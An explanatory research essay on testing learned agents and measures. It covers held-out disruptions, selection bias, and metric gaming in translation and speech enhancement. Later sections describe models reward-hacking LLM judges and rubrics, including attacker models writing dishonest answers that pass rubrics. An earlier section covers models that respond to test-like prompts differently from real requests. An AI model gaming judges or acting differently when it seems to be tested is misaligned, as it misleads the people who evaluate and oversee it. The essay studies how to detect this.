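Agents with a clock can still learn when to be cautious even if the disruption comes at a random step in each training episode. Suppose each 1,000-step episode has exactly one disruption, equally likely at every step. At the start, the chance that it will come in the next 50 steps is 5%. If it hasn't come by step 900, that chance has risen to 50%, so the agents benefit from being more cautious. After the disruption, they can eat without restraint because there won't be another.

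A constant chance of disruption at every step removes both clues. With a chance of 1 in 500, an episode has two disruptions on average, and about 14% of episodes have none. A disruption doesn't become more likely the longer the agents wait. Random action repeats have the same property. Researchers can train this way and still put a single disruption in each test episode, which keeps the scoring simple.

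### When a prompt looks like a test

In language models, the corresponding cue is in the prompt. Test prompts often have features that ordinary requests lack, such as an artificial scenario or wording from a public benchmark. A model trained on many test prompts could respond to those features much as an agent responds to step 480, and its score would then describe only its behaviour in tests. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the model's responses to test prompts and to realistic requests that pose the same choice. A difference would be a reason not to take the test score as a guide to ordinary behaviour, though it wouldn't prove that the model is responding to test features, since the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

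### Testing for a learned timetable

Moving the disruption is the most informative way to check whether trained agents depend on its timing, and it requires no new training. Agents trained with a removal at step 500 could be tested with removals at steps 100, 300, 450, 490, 500, 510, 550, 700 and 900. For each one, the experimenter plots the share of performance kept, *q*, rather than the score. The formula needs the correct time of the disruption, an assumption that Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues list among their study's limitations, so the experimenter has to update *t<sub>d</sub>* with every shift.

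Policy B's plot would have a narrow peak around step 500. A gentle slope is harder to interpret, because a late disruption leaves less time to recover and may hit a tree in a different condition. A control group, such as agents trained with random timing, helps here. If moving the disruption lowers both groups' performance by the same amount, the fixed schedule probably isn't the cause.

Another check is to leave the disruption out. Agents that follow a timetable will still hold back around step 480 in anticipation of a loss. This often requires no new runs, because the resilience score already needs an undisturbed run as its reference. The same run can also show whether agents turn cautious at step 500 whatever happens. If they do, they lower their own reference for the second half, which makes it easier to match after a real disruption.

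The experimenter can also look for changes in behaviour just before the disruption. Suppose each of two agents eats an apple every ten steps. Over 500 episodes, the pair should eat about 2,000 apples between steps 480 and 500, and about as many between steps 400 and 420. If each apple is eaten independently of the others, each total will typically vary by about 45 by chance, so a drop of 200 would stand out. The harvest can also drift as the tree changes, so the control group is useful here too.

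Pednekar and colleagues record when an agent begins an unbroken series of attempts to open the oven that lasts until the soup is ready. An agent that starts trying at once will get the soup whatever the interval is, while one that waits and starts close to the right moment has learned the interval. This measure adapts well to the orchard, where the equivalent is the step at which the agents stop eating until the disruption arrives. If that step is close to 480 in episode after episode, however many apples are on the tree, the agents are almost certainly keeping time.

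These checks give different results depending on what the agents have learned:

| What the agents learned | Disruption moved | Disruption left out | Just before the usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| To prepare for step 500 | Sharp drop in *q* | They hold back anyway | They eat less |
| A reward suited to a long recovery | Gradual drop as time runs short | No change at step 500 | No change |
| A response to one type of damage | Little change | No change at step 500 | No change |
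| To recover at any time | Little change beyond the control group's | No change at step 500 | No change |

Moving the disruption can't distinguish the last two rows, because the damage stays the same.

If the agents seem to track time, the experimenter can find out how. If the network receives a step count, showing it the same grid labelled as step 200 and as step 490 should be enough, because any difference in its choices comes from the step count. If the network has a memory, the experimenter can erase it at step 450 and see whether the agents still stop eating at 480. Erasing the memory can also disrupt other behaviour, so the experimenter can erase it at step 250 for comparison. A network with neither a step count nor a memory must respond to identical grids in the same way at any step, so any timing in its behaviour must come from the positions of the agents and the apples.

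## Testing on disruptions that training never used

Moving a removal from step 500 to step 700 tests the same kind of damage at a different time, so it can't show how agents respond to other kinds of damage. Testing that requires *held-out* disruptions, which played no part in training or in any choice made before the final test.

### What to hold out

An experimenter can hold out several features of a disruption, and each one tests for a different weakness.

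| Held out | Example in the orchard | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Removal at steps never used in training | The agents rely on the schedule |
| Severity | 90% of apples vanish, after training with 50% | The response breaks down outside the trained range |
| Type | Slower regrowth, after training with removals | The agents learned a response to one kind of damage |
| Which agents are hit | Only the agent that roams loses control | The group depends on one member |
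| Partners | A greedy stranger replaces one agent | The agents' habits work only with each other |
| The simulator | Another team's version of the orchard | The gain depends on details of the program |

A simulator can easily generate thousands of disruptions with new timings and severities. Adding a new type of disruption takes some programming, and using a second simulator takes far more work. Changing one feature at a time helps identify the cause of a drop in performance. The apple study's final test changed timings and types together, so a drop there would have had more than one possible cause.

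The distance between the training and test disruptions matters too. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) trained controllers to swing up a pendulum, optimizing for the worst case among three arm lengths (1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres), and tested them on arms of 1.5 to 1.7 metres. Test performance improved when they moved the longest training length closer to the test lengths. One version of the training set went up to 2.0 metres, so the test lengths fell inside its range, although none of them had appeared in training. A test inside the training range is usually easier than one outside it. Both can be called "unseen", so a paper should specify which kind it used.

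### Whether one kind of robustness predicts another

The broadest evidence on held-out disturbance types comes from Li and colleagues, who trained agents without any disturbance and then tested them under 13 kinds. The agents controlled simulated robot hands, drone swarms, traffic and power grids. The researchers report 3,060 systems, one for each combination of 18 tasks, 34 variants of the training settings and five seeds. They tested each system in 27 ways: once undisturbed, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience. The 82,620 experiments cited in the abstract are these tests, not training runs.

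Six of the 13 kinds of disruption corrupt what agents observe, six corrupt their actions, and one changes the environment itself, such as its masses or speeds. The corruption is random, chosen to do the most damage at each step, or produced by an attacker trained to do damage over a whole episode. It affects either all agents weakly or one agent strongly.

For every pair of disturbance types, the researchers calculated the correlation between performance under one and performance under the other. The correlations were significantly lower between observation, action and environment disturbances than within those groups. They also differed between disturbances of one agent and disturbances of all agents. The paper calls these kinds of disturbance "uncorrelated" in its headings, which is too strong, because success against one kind may still be some guide to success against another, though a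 weaker one.

The second finding is also less certain than it looks. Thirteen kinds form only 78 different pairs, but the degrees of freedom in the paper's first test imply 156 correlations. If the researchers counted each pair twice, the difference among observation, action and environment would probably still be statistically significant after a correction, but the difference between one agent and all agents probably wouldn't.

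A disruption can also resemble something in training without anyone intending it. MADDPG, one of the three algorithms, handled corrupted actions better than the other two. Li and colleagues attribute this to the random noise that MADDPG adds to its actions throughout training to explore. Before calling a disruption held out, an experimenter should check the training method for anything similar.

### A checkpoint that could hardly lose

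The researchers held out all 13 disturbances when training began, but then used them to make choices, including which checkpoint to keep. For early stopping, one of their recommendations, they evaluated each system periodically during training and saved the checkpoint with the highest sum of undisturbed performance, robustness and resilience. This checkpoint scored significantly better than the last one on that same sum.

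The saved checkpoint was chosen for having the highest score, so it could hardly have scored below the last one. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their measured scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would still look about 0.09 better than the last on average. Some of the measured gain may well be real, since robustness can keep changing after ordinary performance has levelled off. Measuring the real gain would require testing both checkpoints again on new episodes, preferably with disturbances that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

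The researchers also picked the best settings for each task by the same combined score. Undisturbed performance rose by an average of 52.6%, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. When they applied these settings to ERNIE, a separate method for training robust agents, the gains over ERNIE's default settings were larger, at 89.4%, 65.8% and 83.0% respectively.

The ERNIE comparison is a partial independent check. ERNIE needed new training runs, so lucky runs in the original search can't explain its gains. But the tasks and disturbances were the same, and wherever the chosen settings included early stopping, ERNIE had the same built-in advantage as in the original comparison. The default settings may also suit ERNIE badly. In both comparisons, undisturbed performance rose by more than robustness did, so much of the improvement may come from agents being better at the task in general.

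### Harder disruptions or an overfitted policy

Suppose agents trained on apple removals keep 80% of their performance after a removal but only 45% when one agent loses control. We can't tell from this drop alone whether they overfitted to removals or whether losing control of an agent is worse for any pair, however well trained.

Two comparisons help interpret agents' scores under a new disruption. A baseline trained without disruptions shows how much the new disruption harms unprepared agents. A *reference policy*, trained by the same method with the new disruption included, shows roughly how well agents can do with practice. If the disruption is simply hard, the reference policy will do badly too.

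A leave-one-type-out table combines these comparisons. The experimenter trains agents on every type except one, tests them on the missing type, and repeats this for each type. With invented figures for the share of performance kept, the result might look like this:

| Tested on | Trained without disruptions | Trained on the other two types | Trained on all three types | Gain that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
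| Apple removal | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Slower regrowth | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 80% |
| Agent failure | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 17% |

The last column is

$$\frac{q_{\text{other two}} - q_{\text{none}}}{q_{\text{all three}} - q_{\text{none}}}$$

where *q* is the share of performance kept. Practice with agent failures would have gained 0.30, and practice with other disruptions gained only 0.05 of that. The agents' weakness there is mostly a failure to generalise. The 80% for slower regrowth looks impressive, but it rests on a total gain of 0.05, which luck in training could easily produce. With five seeds per cell, the table takes 25 training runs. It should appear beside raw harvests, because *q* flatters agents that eat little.

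The baseline also needs about as much training as the robust controller. In the pendulum experiment, the robust controllers learned from three versions of the task at once, so Mankowitz and colleagues tripled the number of training episodes for an ordinary controller, but its performance on unseen versions didn't improve.

### A supply chain with one disruption missing

In *DACRI*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) report real figures for part of such a table. Their system ranks the places where an operator could intervene after a disruption in a simulated supply chain. It aims for the highest net value, the loss avoided minus the cost of acting. They built three chains, each with three disruption templates, such as an export restriction or a fall in purity, and tested the system on a template left out of its training. They compared it with a fixed rule that always intervened at the same buffer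 stock.

| Supply chain | Ranker, familiar | Ranker, left-out | Value kept | Fixed rule, familiar | Fixed rule, left-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 0.069 | 0.065 | 95% | 0.079 | 0.072 |
| Semiconductors | 0.052 | 0.048 | 92% | 0.047 | 0.046 |
| Critical materials | 0.047 | 0.029 | 62% | 0.045 | 0.049 |

Each value is a fraction of the loss that would occur if nobody acted. The fixed rule's figures for familiar disruptions come from the paper's main experiment, so small differences between columns mean little.

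On critical materials, the ranker lost more than a third of its value on the left-out disruptions, while the fixed rule lost nothing. Those disruptions therefore weren't harder in general, and the ranker probably depended on the templates it had trained on. On digital infrastructure, the fixed rule lost 9% and the ranker about 5%, so greater difficulty alone could explain the ranker's drop.

Huang and colleagues also compared a frozen ranker with one retrained for interventions that took effect late or only partly. The frozen ranker did about as well as the retrained one on digital infrastructure and semiconductors. On critical materials, it achieved 83% of the retrained ranker's value on average, and 49% when interventions took effect five steps late.

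The researchers conclude that the concern about circular evaluation is "reduced rather than removed", because all their tests use one family of simulators. If the ranker has learned a quirk that the whole family shares, none of these tests will detect it. The apple study has the same limitation because its larger orchard has new dimensions but similar rules.

### When practice makes a poor reference

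A reference policy isn't automatically the best achievable. The frozen ranker sometimes did better than the retrained one, by up to 21% on semiconductors.

Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) report a more extreme case in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*. They trained simulated walking robots only on fixed recordings, so the robots couldn't practise. An attack on the joints cut one robot's average reward to 595. When they trained that robot on recordings whose actions included the same kind of attack, its average reward under attack was only 21. They explain that the altered recordings didn't contain the outcomes of the altered actions, so the robots couldn't learn which corrections worked.

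If a reference policy does worse than the policy under test, it can't be used to judge how hard the disruption is. The experimenter then needs to train the reference policy for longer or by a different method.

### Performance against severity

A test at only one severity can favour the wrong policy. Suppose policy C keeps 85% of its performance when half the apples vanish and 30% when four fifths do, while policy D keeps 75% and 60% in the same two cases. A test that removes only half the apples favours C, although D is the safer choice if removals might be larger.

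Plotting performance against severity shows how far a policy's robustness extends. The experimenter tests removals of, say, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, marks the range used in training, and adds curves for the baseline and the reference policy. Every curve will probably fall, but a claim of learned robustness shouldn't go beyond the point where the policy's lead over the baseline disappears. When Mankowitz and colleagues drew such curves for two tasks, the robust controllers stayed ahead of the ordinary ones well outside the trained range.

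Very mild disruptions are a poor test of robustness. Li and colleagues found that performance under mild disruption closely tracked performance without disruption, so a mild test largely measures ordinary skill again. The link weakened as disruptions did more damage, possibly in part because severe disruptions ruin almost every policy and leave few differences to measure. Moderate disruptions are probably the most informative.

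*Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI* (Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the group-resilience study mentioned above, reports results at three severities. It measures the severity of a change by how much the change alters the game's rewards and the effects of actions. The researchers generated random changes up to a chosen severity, such as new walls or relocated apples, and calculated what fraction of its earlier performance a group regained. Harvest is a version of the apple game, and in Cleanup agents must also clean a river so that apples can grow. The table compares groups that couldn't communicate with groups that learned to send messages about surprising events.

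| Size of change | Harvest, no messages | Harvest, messages | Cleanup, no messages | Cleanup, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 150 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The groups with messages also earned more before the change, so a low reference doesn't explain their lead. In Harvest, the lead is about as large as the spread between runs, and eight runs are too few to estimate it precisely.

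Keren and colleagues say they study changes that can occur at random times, but in the reported runs only the content of the change is random. The agents also keep training after the change, so the scores measure how well a group relearns. A group could score well without having already learned how to respond to a disruption within an episode.

### Unfamiliar partners

For an agent in a group, the other agents are part of the environment, so replacing them is also a disruption. In Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests from DeepMind, agents can train in the game itself without limit, but they are tested with agents they have never trained with (*Melting Pot 2.0*, 2022). The unfamiliar agents are sometimes a minority, which tests whether the group's cooperation survives newcomers, and sometimes the majority, in which case the tested agent has to fit in with their conventions.

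*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* reports several cases where high training scores didn't carry over to play with unfamiliar partners. In two coordination games, agents that shared their rewards during training did about as well as selfish ones when they played among themselves. With unfamiliar partners, their scores fell closer to those of random play. They had trained only with cooperators, so uncooperative partners could exploit them.

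The suite also has reference policies called exploiters. Each one trains directly on a single test scenario to give a rough upper limit on the score. In Commons Harvest, the exploiters didn't always score highest, because they pursued only their own reward in a game that requires restraint.

Another test in the suite fills every position with copies of one agent instead of adding strangers. This reveals whether a group relies on a fixed division of labour. The test would be easy to add to the apple study, where one agent roamed and the other stayed near the edge. Two copies of the roaming agent might strip the tree, or they might manage well.

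A 2023 contest showed how entrants can do well on held-out partners without learning to cooperate. *Melting Pot Contest*, the organisers' account, reports that several entries beat the established baselines. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analyse results from 51 held-out scenarios. The winner used a policy written by hand for specific games. Top entries were generally more likely to score well in scenarios that didn't require cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries appeared to cooperate better.

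The test used new partners in familiar games, some of which rewarded good play without cooperation. Tešić and colleagues recommend labelling each scenario's demands more carefully. An equivalent for disruptions would be to run an untrained or simple policy on every held-out case first. If that policy does well on a case, a trained policy's success there is little evidence of learned recovery.

The contest's successor for language models held out more of its test conditions. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 competition in which entrants got feedback on public scenarios and the organisers then ranked their agents on new scenarios with unfamiliar partners. Entrants wrote only the code around the language model, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger model. Some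 agents negotiated moderately well but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set becomes less reliable each time its results influence a decision. Suppose a team has 20 fixed held-out episodes and tries ten small changes to its method. None of the changes helps in general, but each raises or lowers the score on these 20 episodes by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the team keeps every change that raises the score and the effects add up, the score rises by about 0.08, even though nobody trained on the episodes. If the team kept only the best change, the score would rise by about 0.03.

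Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout*. Researchers access the held-out data only through an algorithm, which takes a question and compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns only the training answer, so the researchers learn almost nothing about the held-out set. If they disagree, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the researchers need a new held-out set.

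The method suits held-out timings or severities that come from the same distribution as the training ones, but it suits new types of disruption less well. Scores on new types will differ from training scores from the start, and those disagreements would quickly use up the budget. A team can still borrow the idea of limiting what it learns from the tests, for example by having a colleague run them and report only pass or fail.

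Concordia's organisers used a simpler arrangement, with one set for feedback during development and another for the final ranking. A team can draw new random timings and severities for the disruptions in its development set as often as it likes. New types of disruption are harder to find, because a small orchard can be damaged in only so many ways. The team should therefore keep at least one type out of development, test on it once, and report the result even if it is disappointing. If the team changes its method because of that result, the type has become part of development, and the next final test needs a different one.

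## Judging with a measure that training never touched

Testing agents on new disruptions can't expose a flaw in the score itself. If agents have learned to leave apples uneaten because a full tree raises the resilience score, they will probably score well after many kinds of damage, including kinds held out of training. Detecting this requires an independent measure, and a different name and formula don't guarantee independence.

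### When two measures share an error

Write the selecting score S as true quality Q plus a quirk B, the part of the score that has nothing to do with quality. A second measure M also reflects quality, but it may contain a fraction λ of the same quirk:

$$S = Q + B \qquad\qquad M = Q + \lambda B$$

The formulas omit random noise, which averages out over many episodes. If training changes quality by ΔQ and the quirk by ΔB, the two measures change by

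$$\Delta S = \Delta Q + \Delta B \qquad\qquad \Delta M = \Delta Q + \lambda\,\Delta B$$

If the score S rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and 0.08 of that rise is real while 0.12 comes from the quirk, a measure M with λ = 0 shows only the real gain of 0.08. With λ = 0.5, M shows a gain of 0.14 because it includes half of the inflation. λ is negative when M penalises the quirk that S rewards, and M then understates the real gain.

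Anyone who knew λ could solve for the real gain:

$$\Delta Q = \frac{\Delta M - \lambda\,\Delta S}{1-\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.5 this gives back 0.08. In practice λ is unknown, and a wrong guess of 0.3 would give 0.11.

Agreement with human judges doesn't reveal λ either. Suppose that, across ordinary systems, quality has twice the variance of the quirk. A measure with the same quirk as S and a measure with an unrelated quirk of the same size both have a correlation of 0.82 with true quality. Their correlations with S are 1.00 and 0.67, respectively. A team that picks its second measure for its high correlation with S will therefore pick the one with the same quirk, which can't detect the inflation.

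### Choosing translations by their score

Machine translation is a good place to study this, because the field has many automatic metrics and regular human evaluations. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "metric interference" and distinguishes two forms. Interference is *direct* when a metric is used to choose among a system's outputs at test time, and *indirect* when the metric affects the system's weights, for example by being used to filter the training data or supply the training signal. The interference in the apple study was indirect, because the score influenced which agents the researchers ended up with but was never used to select individual test episodes.

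To test direct interference, Pombal and colleagues had a language model produce 20 candidate translations of each sentence. A metric then compared every candidate with the others, and the system kept the one that agreed best with the rest. The baseline was greedy decoding, which builds a single translation from the likeliest next piece of text at each step. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, while chrF and BLEU count character or word sequences that match a reference translation. These are the results from English to Chinese:

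| Method of choosing | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| Best by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| Best by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

COMET and BLEURT scores each rose only when the same metric was used to choose the translations. But three other neural metrics scored both sets of chosen translations above the greedy ones. These averages don't show whether the chosen translations were better in ways that text matching can't detect, or whether the neural metrics share a bias from training on similar data.

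Filtering the training data did less damage. The researchers trained a small model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three metrics. Filtering with CometKiwi improved the results on all nine measures, including chrF, which rose from 24.36 to 26.57. That is good evidence of a real improvement. However, on each filtering metric, the model trained on that metric's selection scored highest, so the scores don't show which filter was best.

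Comparing individual sentences revealed more than the averages did. When the researchers compared a large model with a small one, without using a metric to select outputs, COMET and chrF changed in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they selected outputs using COMET, the two scores changed in the same direction for about 63% of sentences, and for about 33% COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF didn't change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Selecting with BLEURT also left COMET higher than expected from chrF, though by less. COMET's average had hidden this effect because it fell slightly.

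Human judges then provided an outside check in WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual translation competition. A system that chose its outputs by COMET ranked first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs. Human judges did not place it first in all 11, but their evaluation still made it the best of the participants' entries, with wins in eight pairs. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published the next year's automatic ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. They warned that it might favour systems of this kind and that the human ranking would replace it.

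### A correction that barely helps

Pombal and colleagues also tried to repair the distorted metric. Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, using translations that no metric had influenced. For the system that did use COMET, the predicted scores then replace the real ones. If a translation owes its high COMET score to a quirk of COMET, the score predicted from the other metrics should be lower.

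They tested the method on the WMT24 human ratings, using every pair of systems that included the one that chose its translations by COMET. The accuracy for a pair is 1 minus the difference between two levels of confidence that one system is better, one calculated from the human ratings and the other from the metric.

| Measure | All pairs | Pairs of strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, corrected | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
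| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

The correction gained a negligible 0.0001 on all pairs. It gained 0.0071 on strong systems, but that average covers only 32 comparisons, so a change of about 0.23 in the accuracy of just one could produce the whole gain.

The gain is probably so small because the correction relies on MetricX and xCOMET, which are also neural networks trained on similar data and so have much the same quirk. The researchers tried using only text-matching metrics, which probably share less of the quirk, but accuracy fell to 0.61 because those metrics are poor guides to quality. Their best version reached 0.87 on all pairs, but it was the best of 18 compared on the same human ratings, so some of that lead is probably due to chance.

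Replacing COMET with another single metric didn't help either, since uncorrected COMET was at least as accurate as every alternative in the table, despite the interference. An independent measure also has to be accurate, and chrF isn't more accurate than COMET just because it makes different errors. When strong systems are close in quality, none of these scores can replace human ratings.

### A falling second score doesn't prove gaming

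In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) give a reason not to treat the drop in chrF as proof that the gain in COMET was false. They generated up to 1,024 translations of each sentence and kept the one with the highest CometKiwi score. On widely used languages, the text-matching scores improved up to about 16 to 32 candidates and then slipped, while the neural scores kept rising.

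Human ratings of English-to-Japanese translations supported the neural metrics. With 1,024 candidates instead of one, the average rating rose from 45.7 to 62.2 for the smallest model and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest. Each average covers only 50 text segments, but all five models improved. The text-matching metrics had apparently given lower scores to good translations that were worded differently from the reference.

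The same method went badly wrong when translating from English to Icelandic. The neural metrics again rose steadily, but many of the chosen translations contained Chinese. For one sentence, the single candidate was garbled Icelandic with a CometKiwi score of 0.30, while the winner among 1,024 candidates was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80. The drop in the text-matching metrics reflected a real problem, and the neural metrics agreed with each other because they shared a weakness. It would have been hard to tell the Japanese case from the Icelandic one by the scores alone, but anyone who looked at the Icelandic output would have noticed the Chinese.

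### The speech system that listeners disliked

Speech enhancement, the removal of background noise from recordings, provides a clear case of a score rising while quality falls. Researchers often rely on PESQ, a formula that compares a processed recording with a clean one and predicts how listeners would rate the processed one on a scale of roughly 1 to 5. *The PESQetarian* (de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained only to raise PESQ. Its output scored 3.82, compared with 2.78 for the same network trained in an ordinary way and 1.97 for the unprocessed noisy recordings.

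Ten audio experts then listened to samples and rated the PESQ-trained network's output below the noisy recordings the network was supposed to improve, probably because it added high-pitched artifacts. Most of the other automatic measures were also lower for the network's output than for the noisy audio.

The researchers also found that they could raise PESQ scores without a network. Replacing the first sample of each noisy recording with a loud click lifted the average to 3.46, which would have been fourth on a public leaderboard at the time. The click disrupts PESQ's loudness equalisation, so the formula underestimates the noise. Testing the formula on invented inputs, as in the earlier audit of the resilience score, can reveal such flaws before training begins.

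Developers normally use PESQ as only one part of the training signal, so the 2024 experiment was an extreme case. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) tested this usual practice on three versions of one system. Twelve audio experts compared the outputs without knowing which version had produced them. The last column converts their choices into relative strengths that add up to 1.

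| Role of PESQ in training | PESQ | COVL | POLQA | Strength with listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 3.53 | 4.32 | 0.534 |
| Medium | 3.56 | 4.21 | 4.40 | 0.371 |
| High | 3.73 | 4.33 | 4.22 | 0.095 |

The listeners ranked the versions in the exact reverse of the PESQ order. The medium version scored highest by a narrow margin on POLQA, the official successor to PESQ, so POLQA corrected only part of the error.

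COVL rose by 0.80 from the first version to the last, almost as much as PESQ, which rose by 0.82. COVL is a weighted sum that includes PESQ, and PESQ accounts for 91% of the variance in that sum. It also accounts for 59% of the variance in CSIG and 69% in CBAK, two related measures. Papers in this field commonly report all four measures, but any agreement among them is largely due to PESQ being counted in each.

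### Judges from another company

Developers often use a language model to judge answers to open-ended questions. The model checks each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that question, and the reward is the share of criteria met. One safeguard against metric gaming is to train with one judge and test with others.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak judge, and tested it with a panel of three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.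 They trained each version only once, so chance could have affected the exact figures, but models two and four times as large showed much the same rise in medicine.

This way of counting is better than comparing average scores because it isolates what training has just taught the model. It still can't detect a flaw in the rubric, because the training judge and the panel use the same one. The researchers therefore asked the panel to compare the trained model with the original, both with and without the rubric. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, the panel favoured the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubric. Without it, the same three judges favoured the original on 78.4%.

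Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and little was on errors it should avoid. The quirk was in the rubric, so changing the judge left λ high. Judgments without a rubric aren't ground truth either, but all three judges agreed on the direction.

A change in the gap between two judges' scores is more informative than the gap itself, which may exist only because one judge is stricter. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the training judge's score on new medical questions climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. A judge that was always 30 points stricter would have produced a lower curve of the same shape. The stronger judge's errors could also have changed as the answers changed, for example if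 it gave the new style lower scores, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves alone can't rule this out.

A held-out judge can also share a weakness with the training judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some gains disappeared under a stronger held-out judge. Others carried over to that judge, and even to a different judge on another benchmark, although the researchers found that the answers were plainly bad when they read them.

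### Changing the attacker and the checker

Some tests use more than one model to measure the result. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily an answer can exploit a rubric written by a language model. Each task asks for a conclusion that the supplied evidence doesn't support, so an honest answer has to admit this. One model writes the rubric, and an attacker model writes an answer designed to score well on it. A judge applies the rubric, and a checker model uses a prepared list of permitted and forbidden claims to decide whether the answer was dishonest. An attack succeeds if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as an honest one.

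Across eleven rubric writers, attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. The attacker, the checker and two of the rubric writers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The researchers had also used the Claude attacker's results to pick out 45 especially hard tasks. To see whether using Claude had affected the results, they repeated the attacks on those tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The differences among three Claude rubric writers persisted with the new attacker. The attack success rate was 18 percentage points higher against Sonnet than against Opus (confidence interval 2 to 36) and 22 points higher against Haiku than against Opus (4 to 40). These intervals are wide, but the two attackers led to the same verdict on 80% of the rubrics. This is moderate evidence that the differences don't depend on the attacker, though the researchers didn't repeat the full ranking of eleven.

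Changing the checker mattered far more than changing the attacker. The researchers took one set of 45 rubrics and attacks, kept the judge's scores fixed, and changed only the model that decided whether an answer was dishonest. The success rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. All three used the same lists of claims, so any errors in those lists would affect all three results. Changing the attacker alone could not have revealed this difference, because the same checker judged both attackers' answers. It is still unknown whether the rubric writers would rank in the same order under a different checker.

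A robustness study has similar parts if one program searches for damaging disruptions and another scores the response. Each program needs its own replacement test.

### How to choose the measures

A good evaluation starts with outcomes that someone would care about even if no score existed. In the orchard, these include how much the agents eat and whether they eat the last apple, provided that neither was used to choose the method. Such outcomes can still be incomplete, but they leave less room for quirks than a formula that combines several indicators.

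The next step is to list what each candidate measure is made of, including its components, training data, rubric and any models it relies on. Anything a measure shares with the selecting score could inflate its results. A composite that contains the selecting score can appear in the results, but it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The next step is to compare the measures on systems that no metric influenced, such as untrained agents or agents trained on a plain reward. If human ratings exist for these systems, evaluators can also compare the measures' errors. To do this, they put everything on the same scale, subtract the human rating from each measure, and check whether the errors rise and fall together. The two subtractions should use different raters, because otherwise one rater's mistake enters both errors and makes the measures look related when they aren't.

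The same systems provide a baseline for comparing individual episodes. Suppose ordinary agents that eat 60 apples after a disruption typically have a resilience score of 0.75, and the selected agents score 0.82 in episodes where they also eat 60. The extra 0.07 may be inflation, or it may reflect something valuable that the harvest doesn't measure, such as a healthier tree. Someone should watch a sample of those episodes to find out, and the ones where the two measures disagree most are usually the best to inspect.

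Finally, the evaluation should include human or physical ground truth wherever it exists. For a robot, this could be whether it stayed upright and finished the job. Human raters shouldn't know which system produced which output. If people really prefer one system 60% of the time, a study needs about 200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, while a 70% preference needs about 50. A team that can collect only a few ratings should save them for the final test.

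## A complete test protocol with a worked example

An independent measure, such as fresh seeds or held-out disruptions, works only if nobody has used it to make a choice. A complete test must therefore combine these checks in the right order.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, carried out most of a procedure like this on one laptop. A pilot with three seeds had suggested that agents with a memory were much better than agents without one at finding a ball in a small grid world. The full study confirmed the gap with 30 seeds. Reveron-Fonseca then trained memoryless agents that received the number of steps since the episode began. These agents succeeded on 91.7% of episodes on new maps, compared with 95.0% for the agents with memory, so most of the apparent advantage of memory came from knowing how much time had passed.

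### The procedure

1. State the claim, including the smallest gain that would matter. Reveron-Fonseca had required memory to be worth at least 15 percentage points. The measured 3.3 points were statistically significant, but the verdict was still "not supported".
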